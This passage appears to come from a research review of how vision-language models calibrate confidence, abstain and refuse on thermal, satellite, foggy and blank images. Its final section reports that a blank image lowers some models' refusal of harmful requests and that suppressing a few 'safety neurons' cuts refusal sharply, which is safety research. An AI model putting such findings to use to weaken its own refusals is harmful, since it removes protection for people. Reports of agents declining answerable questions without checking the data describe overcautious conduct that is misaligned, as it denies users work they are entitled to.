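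MedCLIP's large calibration error on X-rays also shows that models aren't always overconfident. It was right about 79 per cent of the time on one collection, but the published figures imply that its confidence was close to 50 per cent on nearly every image. A hospital that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would have sent nearly all of them. For an unfamiliar sensor, it is therefore more sensible to measure the error than to lower every confidence by a fixed amount, which could increase the error for some models.

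BioMedCLIP and MedCLIP both have medical training, but BioMedCLIP was better calibrated, so a model's speciality is also a poor guide to its calibration. Sharifdeen and colleagues suggest that BioMedCLIP did better because it learned from a much larger and more varied set of medical images.

### Training models to state better confidence

Further training might improve discrimination even if rescaling can't. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to state more useful confidence about medical images. They made four versions of each multiple-choice question, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and they used its share of right answers as the target for its confidence.

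The training penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and this target. Another penalty applies when confidence doesn't change by the same amount as accuracy. For example, if replacing the X-ray with a black image reduces accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent, the stated confidence should also fall by 30 percentage points. Two further penalties discourage extreme confidence and keep the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

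The researchers trained on OmniMedVQA, a large collection of many kinds of medical image, and tested on new questions from it and two other collections.

| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
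| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

On OmniMedVQA, MedGemma's ECE got slightly worse, but its confidence scores became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A competing method, SteerConf, asks the question several times with prompts that encourage more or less caution. Its ECE was low, at 0.050, but its AUROC was only 0.693. It achieved the low ECE partly by keeping confidence close to the model's average accuracy, which gives little indication of whether a particular answer is right.

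For most medical uses, the trained model looks like the better choice, because a developer with some labelled answers could probably reduce its ECE by rescaling its confidence, while rescaling would not improve SteerConf's AUROC. The penalty for ignoring changes in the evidence also seems to matter, since without it MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell by about a fifth, although its ECE improved by about a tenth.

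On MedXpertQA, the models got only about one answer in five right, and no method raised AUROC much above 0.5. Training made the models less confident overall, which reduced ECE, but their confidence still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The same pattern could appear with images from a sensor that a model can barely interpret.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to state separate confidences for what they see and for the reasoning that follows. This would suit a thermal image, where a model might recognise a person but not know whether the colour means fever. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) questions whether these stated confidences reflect the model's own working. When parts of that working were varied, Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in what it saw barely changed in about 64 to 73 per cent of cases, and in 70 to 79 per cent after VL-Calibration training.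 The training can make stated confidence more accurate on average without making it change in response to mistakes in a particular description.

### Whether a correction carries over to another sensor

A confidence correction fitted on photographs works on other images only if a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on both. Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time when its confidence on a photograph is 0.90. A temperature of 2 corrects this by lowering 0.90 to 0.75. If the same model is right only 50 per cent of the time when its confidence on a thermal image is 0.90, the correction still produces 0.75, which is 25 points too high. The correction doesn't change with the sensor because the formula uses only the model's scores.

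Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, give the best reason for optimism. They fitted temperatures for 35 models, mostly CLIP-type, on ordinary photographs and tested them on other pictures, including sketches and artistic versions of objects. Average ECE fell to about 0.05, whereas the same procedure raised it to about 0.15 for conventional image classifiers. The vision-language models also needed only 40 to 50 labelled images for a good fit.

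A sketch lacks the colours and textures of a photograph, so this is a substantial change. But captioned sketches are far more common on the web than captioned thermal or radar images. The test sets that Tu and colleagues list contain no thermal, depth or radar images, so their result doesn't show that a correction would still work on images from a different sensor.

Results for satellite images are more discouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, some trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. They attached a simple classifier to each encoder and degraded the test images, for example by adding cloud. Calibration worsened, and neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models could make up for the loss. A more elaborate method roughly halved expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud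 but tripled it on clear images.

Training encoders on satellite images did not improve their calibration. On two sets of colour images, satellite-trained and general encoders both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 in clear conditions. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the general ones. The satellite encoders' internal representations changed less as cloud increased, even though they lost just as much useful information. This stability leaves the classifier confident after that information is lost, though a developer might mistake it for robustness.

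Lehmann and colleagues describe cloud as a "near" shift and a new sensor as a "far" one. If a correction can fail when cloud appears in images from the same sensor, it would be unwise to rely on a correction fitted on photographs when the images come from radar. However, the encoders are only one part of a VLM, and a language model might handle uncertainty differently.

Using photographs to choose a different correction may not solve the problem. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven calibration methods on familiar medical images and checked whether the ranking held on images from a new source. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, so the best method on familiar images was no more likely than the others to be the best on new ones. It is safer to fit and test the correction on labelled images from the sensor the model will use.

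### Confidence in fog

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used artificial fog to test whether a model's confidence falls as an image becomes less informative. They tested five small open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary photographs. Each photograph had a red box around one object, and the model identified the object from four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

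The researchers estimated the distance to everything in each photograph and calculated how much of its light would get through the fog:

t = exp(−3.912 × z / V)

Here z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. About 42 per cent of the light from an object 14 metres away gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres, but only about 1 per cent gets through when it is 12 metres.

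Accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of visibility. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 97 per cent of questions correctly at 62.5 metres, 74 per cent at 15.6 metres and 25 per cent at 3.9 metres. The table gives results for the thickest fog, where visibility was 1.95 metres. The last two columns come from separate tests that added a fifth option for declining to answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
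|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.93 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 0.38 | No usable number | 100% | 100% |

Four of the five models kept an average internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84 while doing little better than guessing. To measure how far confidence lagged behind accuracy, Fauzan and Surya found the visibility at which accuracy had fallen halfway to the level of guessing, then looked for the same halfway point in internal confidence. Confidence in these four models never fell that far, even in the thickest fog, so accuracy reached its halfway point at a visibility at least 6.2 times that at which confidence could have reached its own. The distances in metres depend on the researchers' depth estimates, but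 an error that scaled all the estimates equally would not change this ratio.

SmolVLM2's internal confidence fell along with its accuracy, but it was too low even in light fog. In the other models, internal confidence was useful until conditions became bad. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. Asking models to state low confidence when the image was unclear didn't help. Qwen3-VL-2B still stated an average confidence of 0.96 in the thickest fog.

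The option to decline worked much better than the confidence scores, but its wording mattered. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85 per cent of the questions when the option mentioned an unclear image and 53 per cent when it was "I don't know". In a similar test with simulated water, it never chose "I don't know" for more than 30 per cent of the questions. A high rate of declining doesn't prove that a model can recognise an unclear image, since SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option for 96 per cent of the clear photographs.

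The kind of question mattered even more. When the researchers asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the boxed object was a dog, four of the models almost never declined to answer in the thickest fog. They answered "no" to nearly everything, usually with very high internal confidence. A robot whose software asked such a model "Is that a person?" in thick fog would probably get a confident "no".

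Ordinary robustness tests can miss this problem. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the five fog levels in a widely used test correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. In that range, these models still did almost as well as on clear photographs.

Fog is only an analogy for a change of sensor, since a thermal image can be sharp. But the study shows that a model's confidence can stay high after the evidence for its answer has disappeared, even when the image is visibly foggy. Larger models may do better, and Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell to 0.61, but the study tested no model with more than 5 billion parameters.

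### Thermal, depth and radar images

No published study seems to report calibration figures for VLMs that write answers about thermal, depth or radar images. Researchers usually measure other things when they test these models. For example, *Earth-OneVision* (2026) evaluates a satellite model on infrared, multispectral and radar images. The model got 80.68 per cent of the radar questions right, but the tests score accuracy and caption quality, so they don't show how confident it was in its wrong answers. The published results for MIRA-Bench, on depth maps near mirrors, cover only accuracy.

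Calibration figures exist for other kinds of radar model. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports expected calibration error for networks that combine radar and optical images to label the land type in each pixel, and some of the recent ones are fairly well calibrated. A general VLM probably won't be as well calibrated, because it was trained on few radar images and can give almost any answer, while these networks learn directly from radar images and choose from a short list of labels.

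On thermal images, models will most likely be overconfident on tasks they find hard, such as counting people in a crowded street. On radiology images and images with fog, models have been highly confident while getting many answers wrong. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is much harder to predict, because it varied widely between models even on the same medical scans.

Temperature readings would need a different test, since an answer can be slightly wrong or very wrong. A model could give a range that it is 90% confident contains the true temperature, such as 33 to 35 °C. Researchers could then check how often those ranges contain the temperatures recorded in *ThermEval*.

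## Whether models decline when the evidence is missing

If a model declined whenever the image lacked the answer, users would have some protection even when they couldn't rely on its stated confidence. Some recent models do this well on satellite data when "insufficient evidence" is an accepted answer. Without that option, most models rarely decline, and some that decline readily also decline questions they could have answered.

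### Scoring abstention

A test of abstention needs both answerable questions, for which the images contain the evidence, and unanswerable ones, for which they don't. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and the false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. Recall alone is misleading, because a model that declined every question would score 100 per cent.

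In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told LLaVA-1.6, an open model, to decline when the evidence was insufficient. On UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, this instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 33.2 to 93.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones from 37.5 to 6.1 per cent. The researchers' combined score, the harmonic mean of the two figures, is low when either figure is low. It fell from 35.2 to 11.5 per cent.

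The same problem appears in abstention precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on computer-rendered pictures of rooms, where furniture sometimes hid the object a question was about. About 22 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the picture, and the models could choose "Cannot determine".

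| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45.5% | 50.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 52.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 62.9% | 66.2% |

These figures imply that, out of every 100 questions, GPT-4o declined about 14 of the 22 unanswerable ones and 19 of the 78 answerable ones. GPT-5-mini declined about two unanswerable questions and one answerable one. GPT-4o had the highest recall of the eight models and GPT-5-mini the highest precision, but neither model's choice to decline is a good guide to whether the picture contains the answer. Gemini 3 Flash balanced precision and recall better, but it still answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions.

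Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, put accuracy and abstention into one score:

score = accuracy × max(0, recall − false abstention)

Accuracy here covers only the answerable questions. A model that gets 70 per cent of those right, declines 60 per cent of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declines 10 per cent of the answerable ones scores 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.35. A model that always declines or never declines scores 0. A zero for never declining seems harsh if unanswerable questions are rare, so the separate rates are still worth reporting. The right balance also depends on the use, since declining unnecessarily may delay an analyst by a minute but leave a robot standing still.

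A model's accuracy score depends on how researchers count abstentions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a control system declined 251 of the 696 questions in one set and requested the image. Its accuracy on that set was 46.1 per cent excluding the declined questions and 29.5 per cent counting them as wrong.

### Agents working with satellite archives

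*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on non-photographic data. It tested 12 models as agents that could write and run code as well as view images. Each agent received up to four decades of satellite data for one of 56 places, including infrared bands and temperature readings. The data were largely unprocessed, so the agent had to remove clouds itself. It also had to choose bands and make an image from them before it could view anything.

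The test has 238 questions. Of these, 153 ask for something a formula can calculate from the data, such as whether an area has become greener. Another 73 are recognition questions about what is on the ground or what happened there, such as whether a forest was cleared. The remaining 12 cover periods with too few clear observations to support any conclusion. Models could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, and each model answered every question three times.

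| Model | Declined, insufficient evidence (of 36 runs) | Declined, recognition questions | Declined, calculation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 33 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

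Ten of the 12 models declined in at least 30 of the 36 runs where declining was right. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash did equally well on these runs, but GPT-6 Luna also declined about two in five of the questions it should have answered. GPT-6 Astra correctly declined in all 36 runs, but it also declined 13 per cent of all the answerable questions, compared with 0.4 per cent for DeepSeek Flash.

The high scores also come from a narrow test. The researchers classed evidence as insufficient based on the number of observations and how much of the sky was clear. An agent can check both with a few lines of code, without having to look at a picture and judge that something is missing.

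GPT-6 Astra's unnecessary abstentions were mostly on questions that required it to make its own map of a change, such as forest loss. It declined 58.5 per cent of recognition questions of this kind. The difficulty of mapping can't fully explain this, because GPT-6 Astra and two similar models declined no more than 2.7 per cent of calculation questions that also needed a map. Perhaps a question about what happened somewhere seems to need evidence beyond the satellite data, while a request for a number doesn't.

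When the model declined a recognition question, it had typically used its tools only twice, and in 95 per cent of these runs it had not viewed an image. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely declined, and when it did, it had typically used its tools 12 times and had nearly always viewed an image.

When GPT-6 Astra answered a recognition question that needed a map, it was right in 98.0 per cent of runs, though it may have chosen to answer the easier questions. It declined 25 recognition questions in all three runs. About half of these abstentions were clearly unnecessary, because Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the questions correctly every time. Some of the others may have prevented a mistake, but the test scores an unnecessary abstention the same as a wrong answer.

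Models can analyse pixel values with code instead of viewing the image, so failing to view it is not necessarily a fault. When three models answered the recognition questions again without the image viewer, their scores barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, got 55 of the 73 right in all three runs, compared with 59 before. The fault is to stop without either viewing the image or analysing its pixel values. In one case, a third of the runs with satellite data ended in "insufficient evidence", while models that received no data recalled the year of a well-known wildfire, the 2018 Carr Fire.

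Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem, and its stated confidence also gave users little warning of wrong answers. It gave 89.1 per cent of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and 84.9 per cent of those were right. Its accuracy was 25.7 percentage points lower on questions that needed a map than on those with a ready calculation, but its average confidence was only 0.03 lower. Claude Opus 5.5 was, if anything, underconfident, since 79.0 per cent of the answers it rated below 0.7 were right.

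Agents handle faulty evidence worse than missing evidence. When the researchers altered one satellite's readings and left the others unchanged, 53.5 per cent of previously correct answers became wrong. Agents blamed the instrument in only eight of 228 wrong runs. In one wrong run, GPT-6 Astra found that a measure of greenness in New Cairo had dropped abruptly in 2018. It wrote that it had not verified the cause, but still answered that the area had become less green. DeepSeek Flash compared the same readings with those from other satellites, discarded the altered ones and answered correctly. It used its tools 66 times to do this, while GPT-6 Astra used its tools eight times.

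*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three leading VLMs, which declined to answer when evidence was missing but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. This matters for depth maps near mirrors and for badly adjusted thermal cameras, where readings are wrong rather than missing.

### Teaching a satellite model to reject misleading questions

In *VHM*, an earlier attempt to improve abstention, Pang, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a satellite model partly on misleading questions. Their honesty data contain more than 45,000 questions about images taken from above, and people checked every answer. Some questions ask for the colour or position of an object that isn't there. Others ask for the colour of an object in a greyscale image, much like asking about a car's paint in a thermal image.

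The table gives the results for questions about colour. For the misleading ones, the model had to avoid naming a colour.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Object absent | Greyscale image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.0% | 23.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 47.6% | 8.3% | 39.0% |
| CogVLM | 31.3% | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| VHM | 81.5% | 93.3% | 93.0% |

CogVLM got every greyscale question right but fewer than a third of the ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues average accuracy on the two misleading categories, then average that with accuracy on ordinary questions. VHM scores 87.3 per cent by this formula and CogVLM 57.6 per cent.

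VHM had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on the same types of question and the other models were not. Its results were also weaker on questions about the relative positions of objects, where it correctly handled 87.7 per cent of the misleading questions but only 47.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Part of its success may therefore come from a general tendency to answer that something is absent.

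Honesty data also worked much better in a model already trained on satellite images. When Pang and colleagues used the same data on a version without that earlier training, its overall honesty score was 61.7 per cent instead of 80.5. A model that can't recognise ships from above can hardly tell that a picture contains none.

### Why models answer anyway

Models may fail to decline because they don't detect that evidence is missing, or because they detect this and answer anyway. Several studies support the second explanation, at least for photographs and video.

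*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested models on questions written about unedited photographs, excluding any question whose wording gave away whether it was answerable. When simply asked the questions, eight open models declined 11.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed models declined 16.3 per cent. When asked instead whether the photograph could answer the question, the open models recognised 78.0 per cent of the unanswerable questions and the closed models recognised 94.9 per cent, but the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable ones.

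This difference may help explain the high scores in EarthRecord, where every answer form offered a way to decline. The wording of such an option also mattered in the fog tests. But offering a way to decline isn't always enough, since GPT-5-mini had one in the rendered rooms and hardly used it.

Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair shows the outcome and the other doesn't, for example because a wall hides a collision or the video ends before tumbling dice settle. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, declining 49 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a combined score of 0.292. When models were told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the share of unanswerable questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined rose from 30 to 83 per cent, while the share of answerable questions it declined rose only from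 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. Smaller models were less selective. For example, Gemma 4 E4B went from declining 2.8 per cent of answerable questions to declining 25.6 per cent.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell answerable from unanswerable videos in one set, and tested it on a different set. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, using the best layer for each test. The classifier did about as well on videos where the model had given an unsupported answer. So the model's internal activity often reflected the missing evidence, even when the model did not decline to answer.

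To test whether this information affected the reply, Pramono and colleagues strengthened the internal pattern associated with missing evidence while the model processed answerable videos. The model's abstention rate rose from 11 to 54 per cent with the "I don't know" instruction, but only from 0 to 1 per cent with the ordinary prompt. The pattern therefore seemed to need the instruction to affect the answer. This dependence was weaker in Gemma and absent in LLaVA-Video, so it isn't a general feature of VLMs.

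Models also declined far more often when the question was faulty than when the video lacked the evidence. For example, GPT-5 Pro declined 23.8 per cent of questions with a false premise, such as a ball of a colour that wasn't there, but only 0.4 per cent of those where the video ended too early. Thermal images are likely to cause the second kind of problem, because they don't record colour, but a question about the colour of a car is still a reasonable one to ask.

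Some evidence points to the same gap with medical images. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gave a model 60 questions from an Italian medical exam with a blank picture in place of the real one. The model pointed out the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. Under pressure, it answered even those questions.

He and Chen suggest that models fail to decline because training mostly rewards replies with content. To correct this, they train the model to state whether it will answer or abstain before it writes the rest of its reply. On photographs, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of correct decisions from 59.3 to 88.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Like TIDE, which trains models on blank and wrong images, the method needs examples of when to decline.

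### Adjusting the internal signal

Hasanov and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.6 decline unanswerable questions without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that were active when the model correctly declined a question and others that were active when it correctly answered one. As the model read a new question, their method strengthened three of the declining features and weakened three of the answering features. It made larger changes when the declining features were already active, to avoid disturbing the model's responses to answerable questions.

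The improvement was modest. On UNK-VQA, the model declined 50.3 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 33.2, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5 to 31.5 per cent. The harmonic mean of the two rates rose from 35.2 to 38.7 per cent. A simpler version that adjusted the internal activity without separating it into features reached 38.2 per cent, so the autoencoder added little.

Results on a second test, MM-UPD, depended on why the question was unanswerable. Each item has an answerable and an unanswerable version, and the model must handle both correctly.

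| Method | Correct option missing | Options don't fit the question | Question doesn't fit the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Instruction to abstain | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Best confidence-based method | 41.3% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| Adjusted features | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The adjustment was the best method only when the question didn't fit the image. Hasanov and colleagues write that it beat the instruction in all three categories, but their figures show otherwise in two of them. They conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention. A developer who wanted a model to decline questions about colour in thermal images would probably have to look for features using examples of such questions.

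### How far the results extend to other sensors

None of these studies tested abstention on thermal, depth or radar images. EarthRecord comes closest because it includes infrared and temperature data, but its agents could work from the numbers and often viewed no image. Explanations for why models answer when the evidence is missing are based mainly on photographs and simulated video.

Models tend to answer unless the prompt invites them to abstain, and this tendency will probably carry over. It appears in many models and with several kinds of image, and it seems to arise after the model has processed the picture.

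It is less certain that a model would detect the missing evidence. In TRAPSBench, the internal signal from the wall tests also worked on other kinds of video, where it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate on answerable questions from 11 to 75 per cent. The signal from the cut-off video tests raised it only to 15 per cent. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes the gap obvious, whereas a cut-off video looks intact. A thermal image of a parked car also looks intact, since nothing in it marks the missing colour. A model might therefore decline more reliably when part of a radar image is blank than when asked about the colour of a car's paint in a thermal image. VHM's results on greyscale images suggest that training could reduce this problem.

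An unfamiliar-looking picture doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 209 rendered views of two objects on a wall, in which the smaller object looked bigger, and asked which was larger. The model answered correctly 25 per cent of the time and chose the smaller object 57 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a false-colour depth map, correct answers rose to 33 per cent and wrong choices to 65 per cent, while replies that were unsure or called the objects equal fell from about 18 per cent to about 2 per cent. Giving the distances in words instead made the model unsure much more often. Another model had estimated the depth map, so the experiment didn't test a real sensor.

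## Whether models still refuse harmful requests

No published test seems to compare how often a VLM refuses the same requests with a photograph and with a matching thermal, depth or radar image. Searches of a large preprint archive in December 2026 found no refusal tests on thermal, infrared, depth, event-camera, radar or satellite images, though a company may have run one privately. The nearest evidence comes from photographs, blank images and medical scans. It suggests that models that refuse openly harmful wording will mostly still refuse it when the image comes from a different sensor. When the danger shows only in the image, models don't refuse reliably even with photographs.

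### Measuring the refusal threshold

A refusal rate can mislead on its own. A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have got better at recognising harm, or it may be refusing more of everything. In their blank-image study, Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities by sending each model 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. They then calculated two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study yes-or-no decisions:

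d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A higher d' means that the refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A higher refusal threshold, c, means that the model refuses less.

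The Clean version of LLaVA-1.5 shows the difference between d' and c. Without an image, z(H) is 0.30 and z(F) is −0.81, so d' is 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.11 and c is −(0.30 − 0.81) / 2, or about 0.25. Adding a plain white image changes these results.

| Input | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Text with a blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | 1.10 |

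The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, but a request had to seem much more harmful for the model to refuse it. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, so a test using only those would have suggested that the image made it more helpful.

As with this model, the threshold moved more than d' did in 16 of the 22 settings, where a setting is one model with its reasoning mode on or off. Pixtral-12B was an exception, because its refusals distinguished less well between harmful and harmless requests. With the blank image, it refused 23.8 per cent of the harmful requests instead of 48.2, while its refusals of harmless ones rose slightly, from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent.

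It is hard to predict whether adding an image will make a model refuse more or less often. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 50.3 per cent of the harmless requests without an image and 77.6 per cent with one. The version of the same model that reasons before answering went from 50.8 to 27.8 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, which had safety examples mixed into its training, became stricter with the image, while the Clean version became more lenient. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others more lenient. They tested only open models, so the results may not apply to commercial services with extra filters.

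### Whether it matters what the picture shows

Zhang and colleagues partly traced how a blank image changes refusal. A language model processes its input from left to right, so an image placed after the request can't change how the model processes the request. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings that used this order.

They also blocked everything after the image from using it. MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9 per cent of the harmful requests without an image, 67.9 per cent with one, and 96.0 per cent with an image and the block in place. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured the average change that the image made to the model's internal state just before it began to answer. When they added that change to the model's internal state for 100 harmless requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

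A thermal or radar picture also reaches the language model as a string of visual tokens, so it will probably move the threshold too. It is less clear whether the shift would be as large as with a photograph. One photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image in most settings, but four settings showed larger differences.

| Harmful requests refused by | No image | Blank image | One photograph | Twenty photographs in rotation |
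|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 93.9% | 69.6% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 72.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning off | 79.8% | 77.1% | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% | 23.8% | 36.2% | 29.5% |

In each of these settings, the refusal rate with a blank image differed by 12 to 18 percentage points from one of the rates with photographs, even though none of the requests referred to the image. Thermal images differ more from everyday photographs than those photographs differ from each other, so a refusal rate measured on photographs may not hold for thermal images, at least in models like these.

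### How much depends on the words

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concludes that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request, not on the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect. For the five models that appear in both studies, the measurements differ much less than the conclusions do. Each cell gives the refusal rate without an image, then with a blank one.

| Model | 472 harmful requests in the safety-neuron study | 655 harmful requests in the blank-image study | 1,319 harmless requests in the blank-image study |
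|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6%, 95.6% | 90.1%, 96.8% | 40.0%, 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0%, 98.5% | 96.9%, 98.5% | 50.3%, 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8%, 97.0% | 97.1%, 97.9% | 40.6%, 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6%, 98.3% | 99.2%, 99.1% | 87.4%, 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3%, 91.2% | 95.4%, 89.6% | 31.5%, 27.8% |

The two studies nearly agree on harmful requests. Most of these models already refused almost all of them, so an image could raise the rate only slightly. The large changes are in the last column, and the safety-neuron study had no requests comparable to those. Its harmless requests were everyday questions, of which Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 2.0 per cent without an image. The study's researchers also chose their 472 harmful requests because models consistently refused them as text, and they say that their conclusion applies to requests of that kind. They did not test MiMo-VL,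 Pixtral or LLaVA-1.5, the models whose refusal of harmful requests fell most when a blank image was added.

The words of a request matter more than the image when the request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Replacing an everyday question with a harmful one raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 2.0 to 97.0 per cent, and no image in either study had an effect that large. But the image can decide whether a model refuses a borderline request, and in some models it can do so for many openly harmful ones.

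The safety-neuron study also gives a reason to expect that models will still refuse harmful wording when the type of sensor changes. In each of ten models, the researchers found between 48 and 130 neurons, less than 0.01 per cent of the total, that helped to trigger refusal of harmful text. Holding these neurons at the activity level typical of safe requests reduced refusal of openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points across conditions with and without images. Since refusal relied heavily on the same neurons whatever the picture, a thermal image would probably leave this mechanism in place.

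*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also supports this. The researchers took the internal patterns associated with refusing harmful text in five models and used them to strengthen refusal when the input included images or video. The method improved safety without further training, but the results depended on which layer they adjusted and how strongly.

The search for neurons that respond to harmful pictures was much less successful, finding between zero and nine per model. Suppressing them lowered refusal by 3 to 40 percentage points on pictures from the collections used to find them, but the effect mostly vanished on pictures from other sources. The researchers suspect that these neurons respond to surface features of particular collections. If so, the neurons are unlikely to respond to the same danger in a thermal image, which has different colours and textures.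 The models still refused many of the requests with new pictures, so these refusals must depend largely on something more spread out within the model. Nobody has tested whether that carries over to images from another sensor.

### When the harm is only in the picture

To isolate the effect of the picture, the safety-neuron study paired harmful images with one neutral request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown. The request is the same whether the picture shows someone baking bread or building a weapon, so the model has to use the image to decide whether to refuse.

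| Model | Refused when the picture showed a harmful activity | Refused when the picture contained harmful writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning version | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% |

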